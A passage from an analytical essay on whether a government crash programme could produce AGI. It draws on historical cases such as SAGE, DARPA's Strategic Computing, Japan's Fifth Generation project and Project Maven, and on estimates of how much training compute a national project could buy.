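SDI suggests that a rival and a sponsor can be enough for years of research. But its spending averaged about $3.4 billion a year, less than 0.1 percent of GDP, whereas the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 percent in its peak year. The government also never funded full-scale production, as Roosevelt did for the atomic bomb in December 1942. A specified product and a credible route to it seem to matter most when a government decides whether to move from research to full-scale production.

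American energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s fits this pattern. President Carter called the crisis the greatest challenge the country would face apart from preventing war, so the programme had a threat to respond to and a sponsor. But it had several goals that sometimes conflicted, including cheap energy and a cleaner environment, and the Congressional Research Service puts its peak spending at 0.1 percent of GDP. The service also notes that the government was the customer for the bomb and for Apollo, while energy technology had to sell to private buyers. All three programmes are consistent with this rule, but three are too few to establish it.

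### When would AGI be a Manhattan Project away?

AGI has no equivalent of the 25 pounds of uranium, because specialists disagree about what would count as AGI. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas took up the separate question of whether there is a credible route to AGI. They asked how anyone could tell that AGI had come within reach of a massively funded engineering project, a stage they call the "runway".

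Their argument depends on what they call a problem's surface area, meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. They think that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. The physics was too immature for anyone to know how to use the money. Ten years later, scientists had split the problem into jobs such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and the government could speed up each one by spending more.

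Levin and Maas set out three possibilities for AGI. Researchers might still need basic discoveries before a crash programme could work, which they thought most likely. The discoveries might already exist, so that larger versions of current systems would be enough. Or there might never be a stage at which a crash programme would work, because one last insight, requiring few resources, would suddenly turn existing technology into AGI. They recommended monitoring six signals.

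| Signal | What would suggest that a sprint could work |
|---|---|
| Sub-problems | Researchers can list separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI |
| Production function | They can estimate how much performance extra chips, data or training time will buy |
| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights |
| Parallel work | Teams can try several ways round an obstacle at once |
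| Feedback speed | Experiments give results quickly |
| Behaviour of key actors | Laboratories seek far more money, or governments become more nationalistic or secretive about AI |

The last signal is useful because outsiders can see who suddenly starts spending, even when the research itself is classified or proprietary. In 2020 it was evidence against a runway. No AI laboratory had a multibillion-dollar annual budget, and training GPT-3, the leading language model of the day, had cost an estimated $12 million, less than the price of the pilot's helmet and a full load of missiles for one F-35 fighter.

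Levin and Maas expect governments to change their minds abruptly about a crash programme. As long as no such programme could reach AGI, a state loses little by cooperating with its rivals. Once one looks feasible, each government can reason that its rivals could attempt it too, and start first even if it is unsure that the programme would work. On this argument, a credible route to AGI helps to create the rival that each government fears. The MAUD Committee reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb, noting that its methods would probably occur to "any capable physicist", including a German one.

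A government could easily start a crash programme too early. Levin and Maas accept that nine out of ten such programmes might fail, but they think the possibility that the tenth would succeed is reason enough to watch for one.

### Does more computing power supply the missing route?

The best candidate for a route to AGI is training larger models on more chips. A model's errors fall fairly predictably as developers increase the computing power used in training, so they can measure the trend on small models and estimate how a larger one will perform before paying for it. This is the production function that Levin and Maas wanted, at least for some measures of performance, and it means that progress depends heavily on equipment. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* likewise describes a race that relies on known mathematics and model designs and a great deal of infrastructure.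 A ministry could price the chips and power stations much as the MAUD Committee priced its plant.

AI developers can test their methods on a small scale, which the committee could not do. But the committee could estimate how much uranium an explosion would need, whereas nobody knows at what point on the AI trend a model would become AGI. A falling error rate shows that a model is getting better at what its developers measure, but not that ten times the computing power will let it do every job in a ministry.

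Human-level thought may also depend on basic operations that nobody has discovered, as Levin and Maas suggested. Partly for this reason, Chessen and Martell want public money for alternative approaches. They argue that private investment concentrates on one family of models and that China might succeed with another. If they are right, a crash programme that spent everything on chips could lose to a cheaper one that took a different approach.

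However, large models have kept improving with scale, and each new ability makes it harder to argue that the approach has reached its limit. A government could now approve a credible plan to train the world's largest model. But nobody could promise that the model would be AGI, so the plan would meet the route condition for building the largest model, not for building AGI.

### How large could a national project get?

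In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calculated how large a training run a US government project could buy. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend a share of GDP comparable to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They measured the size of the run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

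1. NASA's whole budget peaked at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the Apollo years, which is $244 billion a year today. They assume three years of spending at that rate, with 80 percent of it going on hardware.
2. In 2025 a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second on Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. They expect that figure to improve by 30 percent a year.
3. The project runs all its chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of their maximum speed. Using less precise arithmetic doubles the output.
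4. Multiplying these together gives 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
5. As a check, they project Nvidia's sales in the United States instead of a government budget. Pooling those chips would give the project the equivalent of about 27 million H100s and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.
6. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to put the project first in the queue.

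The main estimate is that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that runs of that size would be possible by 2030 without a national project. The project would therefore bring such a run forward by two or three years.

The result depends heavily on the budget. At the Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4 percent, the first method gives only about 6 × 10²⁸. It also requires three years of heavy spending, so a project that started in late 2026 could not use it to meet the original date. The second method remains more feasible because it relies on chips that companies were going to buy anyway.

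Berg and Ho acknowledge that they assume ample money and political support. They also warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that engineers have to do some test runs one after another, however much money they have. Even a project that reached 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on time would show only that a government can train a very large model.

### Companies already spend more than a Manhattan Project

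Annual spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, according to the Congressional Research Service. Berg and Ho put the same share of today's GDP at $122 billion, slightly more than Chessen and Martell's figure.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending for that year, roughly six times as much. The comparison is loose because the companies' spending covers facilities worldwide and pays for cloud services and other businesses as well as AI training. It still shows how much has changed since Levin and Maas pictured a crash programme as ten to a hundred times larger than any existing project and beyond the means of private companies. Ten times $725 billion would be almost a quarter of American GDP.

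Spending on this scale suggests, by their sixth signal, that companies think money can now buy progress. But it could also mean that they expect a good return from selling today's AI, whether or not AGI follows.

Company spending on AI weakens the financial case for a state project. In 1942 nobody else was going to pay for a uranium plant. Today a government could spend as much as the Manhattan Project did at its peak and still add only modestly to what companies spend. It could contribute more by pooling the companies' chips, which would require legal authority more than money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power.

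### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to who makes the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a powerful model. Gibbons finds the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, while the harm from a released model depends on what many other people later do with it. She wants the US government to have time to deal with such threats, and a crash programme would leave it less time.

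Who controls the work also affects whether a government approves a crash programme. Mint calls the atomic bomb and AI efforts polar opposites because the US government initiated and oversaw the bomb. The historian Adam Tooze, in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new 'Manhattan Project'"), points out that business leaders now fill the role once held by scientists, soldiers and officials, and that they depend increasingly on Wall Street for money. Chessen and Martell object to the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" because they expect it to be valuable in countless fields. That range of uses makes AGI attractive to more parts of a government, but it also makes it harder to specify what a programme should build.

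Fear of a rival is the easiest condition for AGI to meet. The American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 already wrote of a race, and the German case shows that this condition can be met even when the rival isn't racing.

A sponsor for an AGI programme would be hard to find. An official with Bush's access to the president might well get a budget approved, but would also need authority over the companies that own the chips and employ the researchers. Bush's office paid for the uranium research through contracts, and the Army took over those contracts when it took over the project in 1942 and 1943. The leading AI companies rely mainly on private money, so a government could not take over their work as easily.

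## What happened when governments funded machine intelligence?

Governments have paid for research into intelligent machines since at least the 1960s. American programmes were usually labelled military, whatever the researchers' aims, while Japan announced intelligent computers as a civil goal in 1981. None of these programmes produced a machine that matched people across most kinds of thinking. They are still useful precedents for a state AGI project, because officials had to decide what to ask for, how to describe it to whoever controlled the budget, and what to do when results were late.

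*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a detailed history of the American side. The Pentagon's research agency commissioned the book, argued with the historians over who would control its conclusions, and then withdrew its funding. The book is therefore not an official history, though the historians never got full access to the agency's files.

### A flight trainer that became a computer

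Whirlwind began near the end of the Second World War, when the US Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a flight trainer that could imitate different aircraft. The engineers decided that they needed a fast digital computer to run it, and they soon cared more about the computer than about the trainer. The Navy was now paying for a general-purpose machine it had not asked for. Delays and rising costs put the project in danger.

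Whirlwind survived because the Air Force needed it for air defence. In the early 1950s American officials feared Soviet bombers carrying nuclear weapons, and the Air Force wanted a network of computers to collect radar reports and direct fighters towards intruders. MIT's new Lincoln Laboratory took over Whirlwind, and magnetic core memory made the machine good enough for the job. A trial network on Cape Cod began operating in October 1953, and Whirlwind turned its radar data into directions for fighters as the data arrived.

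The national system was called SAGE, for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. IBM built the computers in pairs, and each pair weighed 275 tons and contained 50,000 vacuum tubes. The first pair began operating in 1958, 26 more pairs followed, and six were still running in 1983. Roland and Shiman quote the journalist Robert Buderi, who judged SAGE the most expensive military research and development project since the Manhattan Project.

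SAGE contributed a great deal to computing in general. Its engineers pioneered modems, computer graphics, networking and time-sharing, in which several people use one computer at once. IBM used what it learned from SAGE in the commercial machines that made it the dominant computer manufacturer.

Whirlwind is a rare real example of the survival test, since the work continued after the trainer was dropped. But it continued only because another military use turned up in time. Whirlwind is also evidence that a narrow programme can produce a general technology. However, a general-purpose computer is much easier to build than a general intelligence, because it only has to run the programs people write for it.

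### Open-ended research under a military label

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was a small Pentagon office that President Eisenhower created after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1962 it opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office, under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. The new office's official purpose was to improve command and control, which is how the military gathers information and gives orders.

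Licklider's own purpose was much broader. In 1960 he had written that he hoped human brains and computers would soon work together so closely that the pair could think as no human brain ever had. He wanted machines to help people rather than replace them, so this was not quite a plan for AGI, but his office also paid for AI research. Its largest project at MIT was Project MAC, whose name stood for both "Machine-Aided Cognition" and "Multiple Access Computer".

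The office gave most of its money to a few universities, mainly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, and attached very few conditions. Allen Newell, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon, recalled telling ARPA in general terms what the money was for. After that, he said, "we did what we thought was right with it". The office spent less than $1 billion on all its work, including AI, in its first two decades.

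That sum bought the country time-sharing, interactive graphics and the ARPANET, the computer network that led to the internet. AI took longer to produce anything useful. The office would probably fail the direction test for a deliberate AGI project, because the researchers chose the research that the state paid for.

Historians differ in how much weight they give to military motives. Paul Edwards describes American computing in these years as a "closed world" shaped by military needs. Roland and Shiman put more weight on the belief of the office's directors that computers were good for the country and so must be good for its armed forces. SAGE fits Edwards's description well, but the ARPANET fits it less well because the office developed the network without direct military support and the armed services became interested only once it worked.

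### What the Mansfield Amendment changed

In 1969 Congress adopted an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that required defence research to have a direct link to a military function. Many Americans thought the Vietnam War showed that the Pentagon was out of control, and Mansfield wanted it to focus on its main job and leave basic science to agencies such as the National Science Foundation. Roland and Shiman describe the amendment as a ban on basic research by the Department of Defense, which would be a stronger rule, because basic research can have a military link. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to ARPA's name, making it DARPA, as a reminder of whom it worked for.

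Larry Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, remembered two effects. He had to include more development work alongside the research so he could defend the mixture. He also changed how the office described AI to Congress, emphasising its possible impact and leaving out the theory.

The sharper change came in 1975, when George Heilmeier became DARPA's director. He asked what was new in every proposal, how he would know it was making progress, and what would count as success. Heilmeier recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get the money to good people without asking questions, which he refused to do. He cut speech research heavily when it missed its targets, and he backed a simulated naval command centre that could model war games for the Pacific Fleet. Basic research fell from about 60 percent of the computing office's spending at the start of the 1970s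 to 42 percent in the 1980 budget.

It is hard to say how much of this Mansfield's amendment caused. It was in force for about a year, and Heilmeier arrived five years after its repeal. Roland and Shiman connect both Mansfield and Heilmeier to a wider mood in Washington, where Vietnam and then Watergate had made Congress suspicious of large government programmes. Roberts's recollection suggests an earlier effect, but part of what he describes is a change in how sponsors wrote about the work, which a laboratory could continue unchanged.

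Demands for a military use left some general technologies unharmed. Robert Kahn, a DARPA engineer who worked on networks, easily justified his projects to Heilmeier because they worked and the armed services could already use them. AI researchers could promise only that uses would follow. The rule favoured general technologies that were nearly ready over those still far off, and AGI would have been among the furthest off.

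### Japan makes intelligent computers a national goal

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their parts, from vacuum tubes to transistors to chips, but the fifth was meant to have something like human intelligence. Work began in 1982, and the ministry did not need a military purpose to justify it.

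Robert Cooper, who had become DARPA's director that July, thought Japan's real motive was translation. He believed that its language put Japan at a constant disadvantage in dealing with Western countries, and that it would pay heavily for machines that removed this disadvantage. If he was right, the Japanese government named a general goal but had a particular use in mind, the reverse of the usual American arrangement.

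Kahn claimed in 1982 that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. He was asking for money at the time, so his figure deserves some caution. The Japanese researchers built parallel computers designed for logical reasoning, but by the time the project closed in the early 1990s, they had not built the intelligent machines the ministry had promised. Ordinary computers had improved so quickly that there was little demand for specialised ones.

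Britain answered with the Alvey programme, which from 1983 paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software, easier ways of using computers, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Its main aim was to help the British computer industry compete, and machine intelligence was one part of that. The programme produced plenty of joint research but did not restore the industry's position, and it ended when its fixed term ran out.

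The American answer was larger and aimed more directly at machine intelligence.

### Kahn's plan and Cooper's version

Kahn took over Licklider's old office in 1979. He believed that chips, computer design and AI were ready to advance quickly if somebody funded the work. Cooper, an engineer who had run a NASA space centre, liked the idea but wanted to know what the uses would be. Kahn mainly wanted to fund research and let the uses emerge.

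In his first draft of the plan, from September 1982, Kahn wrote that the main challenge was to build computer systems that "model human capabilities". He called the AI part "generic applications", meaning programs that many users could adapt, for tasks such as understanding speech. He expected only one or two specific military uses to get very far in the first six years. Roland and Shiman think he borrowed Cooper's word "applications" to describe research he wanted to do anyway.

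Cooper privately raised the idea with influential members of Congress and their aides. They were friendly but told him that several hundred million dollars of new money would need a clear and forceful case. He therefore asked Kahn for military uses, milestones and dates. Kahn objected that research into the unknown does not work like that. His favourite comparison was with Lewis and Clark, the explorers of the American West, who could hardly have described what they would find before they set out.

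Kahn gave way on much of this in his next draft, in May 1983. The draft included three military uses and presented the Soviet Union, instead of Japan, as the reason for urgency. Cooper was still not satisfied. While Kahn was in hospital for surgery, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined from Xerox, rewrite the plan with a small team. The final version came out on 28 October 1983.

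| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six years | Ten years in two phases | Ten years |
| Cost | $648–730 million | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first five years |
| AI topics | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Military uses | One or two, mostly later | Three, mainly in the second phase | Three, setting requirements from the start |

The last row of the table shows the biggest change. Kahn had expected better chips to allow better computers, which would allow better AI and eventually new uses. Conway reversed this order, so that the uses would determine what the AI had to do, and the AI would determine what computers and chips the researchers should build.

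DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) gives the programme's overall goal as "a broad line of machine intelligence technology", to be demonstrated on important defence problems. It promises computers that have human-like abilities to plan and reason and can perform complex tasks with little or no human help. The military uses were meant to "pull" this technology into existence.

### One use for each service

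The final plan had an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes the three as intended to appeal to the armed services. One of DARPA's own published reasons for choosing them was that the mixture should involve all three services.

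At DARPA's request, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. According to its minutes, the task force had to find suitable military uses for "a new class of super symbolic processors". Nobody had built these machines yet, but DARPA had already chosen the technology and was still looking for reasons for the armed forces to want it. The uses were real, but officials chose them partly to attract support, as others had done with the defence case for the interstate highways.

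Congress may have needed them less than Cooper thought. Roland and Shiman conclude that fear of Japan did more than anything else to sell the programme to Congress. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck had warned in a 1983 book that Japan was about to dominate AI. Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the threat and should ask for much more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

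Cooper and Kahn privately disagreed with Feigenbaum. They had been to Japan and thought its researchers were far behind and taking the wrong approach. Cooper used Feigenbaum's argument anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and he admitted that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for it. As with the supposed German bomb, the money depended on what American politicians believed about a rival, although this time the officials asking for it did not share that belief.

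President Reagan signed the funding into law on 8 December 1983. The three uses probably mattered more in the Pentagon, where admirals and generals who saw nothing in the programme for them could have blocked it. They also drew opposition from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new campaign group, which argued that anyone who took the money, even to work on chips or theories of thinking, would be helping to build "killer robots".

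The three uses did give the programme specific products to build, which the goal of "machine intelligence" had not. Anyone can check, for example, whether a self-driving vehicle has stayed on the road.

### How the vehicle drew attention from the general goal

DARPA planned to spend $295 million between 1984 and 1986, including $159 million on underlying research in AI, computers and chips and $48 million on the military demonstrators. Research spending would likely peak in 1987 or 1988, while spending on the demonstrators would rise quickly in the late 1980s and peak near the end. But the demonstrators affected the general goal sooner, through deadlines, contracts and staff time, as happened with the land vehicle.

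The choice of vehicle changed the research. Kahn had wanted an underwater craft, which would have few obstacles to avoid and could serve mainly as a test of planning and of interpreting sensor data. But the Navy already had secret programmes of that kind, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle for the Army. A land vehicle has to see where it is going, and DARPA estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when computers of the time managed 30 to 40 million. The computer would also have to fit into no more than 15 cubic feet.

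Clinton Kelly, who ran the vehicle project, and Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research, asked experts in computer vision what they could realistically achieve and by when. Kelly thought their answers too cautious and raised the targets by about 20 percent. The experts objected strongly, so he settled on targets in between, which they still considered too hard. He set difficult targets on purpose to force the research forward.

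In 1984 Cooper moved the programme from Kahn's office to his own. That November he put Kelly in charge of a separate office for military uses. Roland and Shiman argue that this cut off the people working on those uses from the research that was supposed to supply them. Kahn had also quarrelled with Conway over who was in charge, and the programme had no unified leadership for the first half of 1984.

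The contracts came in the wrong order. In August 1984, the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a contract to build the vehicle for $10.6 million over three and a half years. Many of the researchers who were supposed to develop its vision system did not get contracts until much later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1984 | Martin Marietta wins the contract for the vehicle |
| January 1985 | Carnegie Mellon (following roads) and Rochester (programming parallel computers) get contracts |
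| February to May 1985 | Three more contracts, for avoiding obstacles and tracking moving objects |
| May 1985 | First demonstration |
| August 1985 | MIT (parallel vision programs) and Advanced Decision Systems (modelling objects) get contracts |
| November 1985 | Second demonstration |
| 1986 | General Electric, Honeywell and Columbia get contracts |

DARPA had planned the first demonstration for November 1985. Late in 1984 it added an earlier one for May 1985, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta could not risk experimental technology on that schedule, so it bought most of the parts ready-made. The vehicle ran on ordinary Intel processors and an image processor that the engineers chose largely because it was available immediately. It used none of the advanced parallel computers that Strategic Computing was meant to develop.

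The demonstration succeeded under its own rules. The vehicle followed a road for 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about the speed of a slow walk. It was allowed to drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance but did so for only 146 metres. DARPA claimed that no autonomous vehicle had ever gone a hundredth as fast. But the software did very little reasoning. It found the edges of the road, worked out the middle and steered along it. Martin Marietta's own researchers compared the software to the human spinal cord and brainstem.

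In November the vehicle passed another test, in which it had to take a sharp curve, stop at a junction, turn round and drive back. In December DARPA added a yearly review, which gave the engineers one more deadline. The vehicle had three purposes: to bring the new technology together, to serve as a test bed for researchers and to meet its milestones in public. Roland and Shiman write that the third was coming to dominate. Kelly sent out news releases and invited reporters to watch, and the vehicle became the programme's showpiece, so its failure would have done the programme serious harm.

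Ohlander had expected this. He worried that Martin Marietta would be too busy preparing for demonstrations to test his researchers' experimental software, so he paid Carnegie Mellon to use a smaller vehicle of its own. Although the programme was meant to connect research with a practical use, it now needed a separate vehicle for the research.

Cooper's approach had some merit. The vision system behaved differently from day to day, depending on shadows and the position of the sun. At Carnegie Mellon the software sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, and the researchers resorted to marking the edges of the path with masking tape. Such problems are easy to miss in a laboratory, and one of DARPA's stated reasons for having the demonstrators was to test the technology in realistic conditions before anybody relied on it.

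### The pilot's assistant and the battle-management system

The other two demonstrators seem to have constrained researchers less, though the evidence about them is thinner. The pilot's assistant would combine five expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, to plan missions, assess threats, suggest tactics, monitor the aircraft and communicate with the pilot. Air Force scientists wrote the requirements, which one of them recalled as almost philosophical. The document set a direction and left the contractors to work out how to follow it. The project served a military purpose without the Air Force dictating every step, so a demonstrator did not have to restrict researchers as much as the land vehicle did.

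The naval work had two parts. One was a shipboard system that would warn of threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. It continued a 1970s Carnegie Mellon project. The other was a system for Pacific Fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where developers installed test versions in a room near the operations centre and fed them the same data that the officers received. Experienced naval staff tested them and reported problems. This was a sensible way to make software that a fleet commander would use, but it was bound to focus the work on that commander's needs.

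Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA used these three demonstrators to steer and measure the programme. Even targets that sounded general could come from the demonstrators' particular jobs. For speech understanding, the targets were 10,000 words in an office and 500 words in a noisy place. The second target would suit a cockpit, which is noisy and where a pilot can ask about fuel with a small vocabulary.

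It was also unclear whether a practical success would count as AI. Keith Uncapher, a DARPA contractor, once asked Allen Newell how much AI there was in the earlier Carnegie Mellon project, which had been a technical success, and Newell said there was none. On that view, a military demonstrator could never prove that machine intelligence had been achieved, because any part that worked would be ordinary software.

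### What was left in 1993

Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion over ten years, which was a lot for computer science but only about a thirtieth of what the government spent on missile defence between 1985 and 1993. Strategic Computing was never a crash programme on the scale of Apollo or the atomic bomb.

Strategic Computing's general goal also lost money and attention for reasons other than the demonstrators. In 1984 the work on gallium arsenide, a material for faster and tougher chips, moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative. A 1985 law to reduce the federal deficit effectively stopped the growth of defence spending and disrupted Strategic Computing along with much else. These pressures would probably have hurt the programme even if it had not included a vehicle.

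The programme did not achieve machine intelligence, though Roland and Shiman credit it with remarkable technical successes. Its leaders dropped the weak parts, renamed the rest "high performance computing", and replaced the goal of machine intelligence with a set of "grand challenges". Work on fast computers could continue under the new name because they had plenty of other customers, which a thinking machine did not.

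Strategic Computing came fairly close to meeting the tests for a deliberate AGI project. Its stated goal was machine intelligence, more than half of its planned early spending was for general research, and DARPA directed the work. But "machine intelligence" in the final plan covered only vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which is well short of nearly all cognitive tasks. DARPA gave up the goal when the demonstrators and the research disappointed, though it kept the computers.

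### Wrong form, or too early?

Three government programmes with quite different forms failed to produce intelligent machines, which suggests that their form was not the main problem. Kahn's supporters could argue that Cooper's demonstration projects spoiled a good research programme. But Japan's Fifth Generation project, a rough comparison, stated its general goal openly and did not have to build a robot for an army, and it also fell short. Licklider's office had given AI researchers even more freedom in the 1960s, and they had not built intelligent machines either.

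The Japanese and American programmes both expected intelligence to come from faster parallel computers manipulating symbols and rules, which weakens the comparison between them. If that expectation was wrong, both could have failed because of it, even if one was better organised.

DARPA's focus on symbolic reasoning seems to have been a mistake, or at least a detour. In June 1983 Cooper told Congress that the military had little use for supercomputers that merely crunched numbers, and that DARPA wanted machines for symbolic reasoning. Kahn had pointed out in his May draft that symbolic reasoning is much harder to divide between many processors, because engineers have to divide it as it goes along, whereas they can usually divide a numerical calculation before it starts. Today's general models are neural networks, which consist almost entirely of numerical calculation. An early revival of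 neural networks reached Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but faded before the programme ended.

A freer programme might have given that approach more of a chance, but Kahn's longer list of 16 AI topics would not have guaranteed it. The list mostly named abilities and tools, such as understanding images or managing a display, rather than competing theories of how a machine might learn to do these things.

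The computers of the time were also far too slow. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, while the machines planned under Strategic Computing would have run 10¹⁰ instructions a second, a hundred million times fewer. The comparison is rough, because other estimates for the brain are thousands of times lower and a computer instruction is not equivalent to a brain operation, but the gap was enormous on almost any estimate. On the figures Berg and Ho use, one dollar's worth of AI chips in 2025 could perform about twice as many simple operations a second as DARPA hoped to get from a whole machine.

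Two members of Lederberg's task force, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, dissented from parts of its 1984 report and doubted that AI was as ready as the plan claimed. Everett had worked on Whirlwind and SAGE, and Brooks had led the software for IBM's most important computer of the 1960s. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe. *ARPA and SCI*, a much later review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly concludes that the results were mixed, perhaps because the bottlenecks were insurmountable at the time. Brooks and Everett's doubts are stronger evidence because they raised them before they knew how the programme would turn out.

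The immature technology therefore seems to be the main reason that nobody got intelligent machines. The form of the programme had more effect on how researchers spent their time than on whether they succeeded. SAGE's engineers also worked towards a military use, which helped them because they could almost build what the Air Force wanted. The vehicle's engineers could not yet build a machine that understood what it saw, so to meet their deadlines they worked on one that could pass the next demonstration.

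These cases are limited evidence for either route. The narrow route gave the United States general-purpose computing through SAGE, but it has had no comparable success with machine intelligence. Japan's is the only government here that openly chose intelligent computers as a civil goal, and its failure with 1980s technology is little evidence of how an attempt with better technology would go.

Meanwhile, companies were taking over much of the work. The federal government paid for about two-thirds of American computer research in the 1950s, but about 15 percent by the time Kahn took over his office in 1979. Kahn's plans made no allowance for the personal computer, which most of DARPA's researchers looked down on. Roland and Shiman note that companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research and development than the billion dollars that went into Strategic Computing.

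## Do weapons and surveillance programmes lead to general AI?

The air-defence project SAGE produced general-purpose computing as a by-product, but the evidence so far is mostly against general AI arriving the same way. Military and police funding has improved narrow AI, but the general models that armed forces now use came mainly from companies that built them for other customers.

### How a narrow programme could widen

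Suppose a border police force pays a company for software that matches travellers' faces to their passports. The contract gives the company labelled photographs to train on and a reason to buy computing power. Its engineers gain experience training models, and steady income from the police lets the company plan ahead.

Police who use a surveillance model then ask for more capabilities. To follow a traveller from one camera to the next, the model has to recognise faces in poor light and from the side. To find "a man in a red coat carrying a child", it has to connect words to images, an ability that would be useful almost anywhere.

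When a company adds a component for each new request, its product does more, but each component is as narrow as before. A product with forty components can't do a forty-first job until somebody builds the part for it. To get closer to AGI, the company would have to train a more general model. A growing list of functions is therefore weak evidence that a programme is heading towards AGI.

### What keeps it narrow

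A contract normally lists the tasks the buyer will pay for, so a company that spends its own money on other abilities may never recover it. Acceptance tests, which a product must pass before the buyer pays, have a similar effect. If the police test how often the software confuses two travellers, the company earns nothing extra for a model that can also summarise case files, and the model may even fail if its size makes it too slow to keep up with the queue.

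Secrecy makes it hard for companies to train their leading models on the records that only an army has. James Mazol, a senior research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), says the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. He wants Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme that would provide data centres owned by the government and operated by contractors. That would ease the restriction, but the military could just as easily use the new chips to train a narrow system, such as a better sonar classifier.

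Programmes usually have separate budgets too. A navy office that pays for sonar can't easily fund a model that would mostly help army translators, even if sharing a model would save both money.

A government could remove all these obstacles by writing open-ended requirements, pooling the budgets and clearing a company's engineers to work with secret data. But it would then be paying for general capability on purpose, and the programme would be close to passing the four tests for a deliberate AGI project. A programme can therefore produce AGI as a by-product only if it succeeds with most of the obstacles still in place.

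### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002, after the September 11 attacks, DARPA opened an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser to President Reagan. Its best-known programme, Total Information Awareness, was meant to find terrorist plots in records such as purchases, travel bookings and messages. Poindexter reasoned that people planning an attack would leave a pattern in these records that software might recognise.

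The office's projects covered an unusually wide range, including recognising people at a distance by their faces or walk, transcribing and translating foreign speech, linking scattered records and simulating how an enemy might react. DARPA planned to connect these as separate tools for intelligence analysts, not to train one general system that could do all of them.

It also had much less data than its name suggested. DARPA told Congress in May 2003 that its researchers were using only intelligence the government could already lawfully use and artificial records made to resemble real behaviour. The agency changed "Total" to "Terrorism" in the programme's name that month, but critics still feared that the government would search the private records of ordinary Americans. In September Congress cut off the programme's funding and closed the office.

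Congress let research on speech and text in several languages continue elsewhere in DARPA. It also exempted some counterterrorism tools described in a secret annex, so outsiders can't fully trace what became of the rest. The language research had wider uses than anything else in the office, and it outlived the surveillance programme much as Whirlwind had outlived the flight trainer, but it had no mandate to build anything more general. The programme also lasted less than two years, which left little time for its requirements to widen.

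### Project Maven

Project Maven has lasted much longer and spread much further. The Pentagon started it in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The software labelled objects in the footage. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

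Palantir built a much wider product, the Maven Smart System. It combines more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, and can suggest which weapon to assign to each target. In May 2024 a five-year contract extended it to thousands of users at five of the military's main commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to $1.3 billion.

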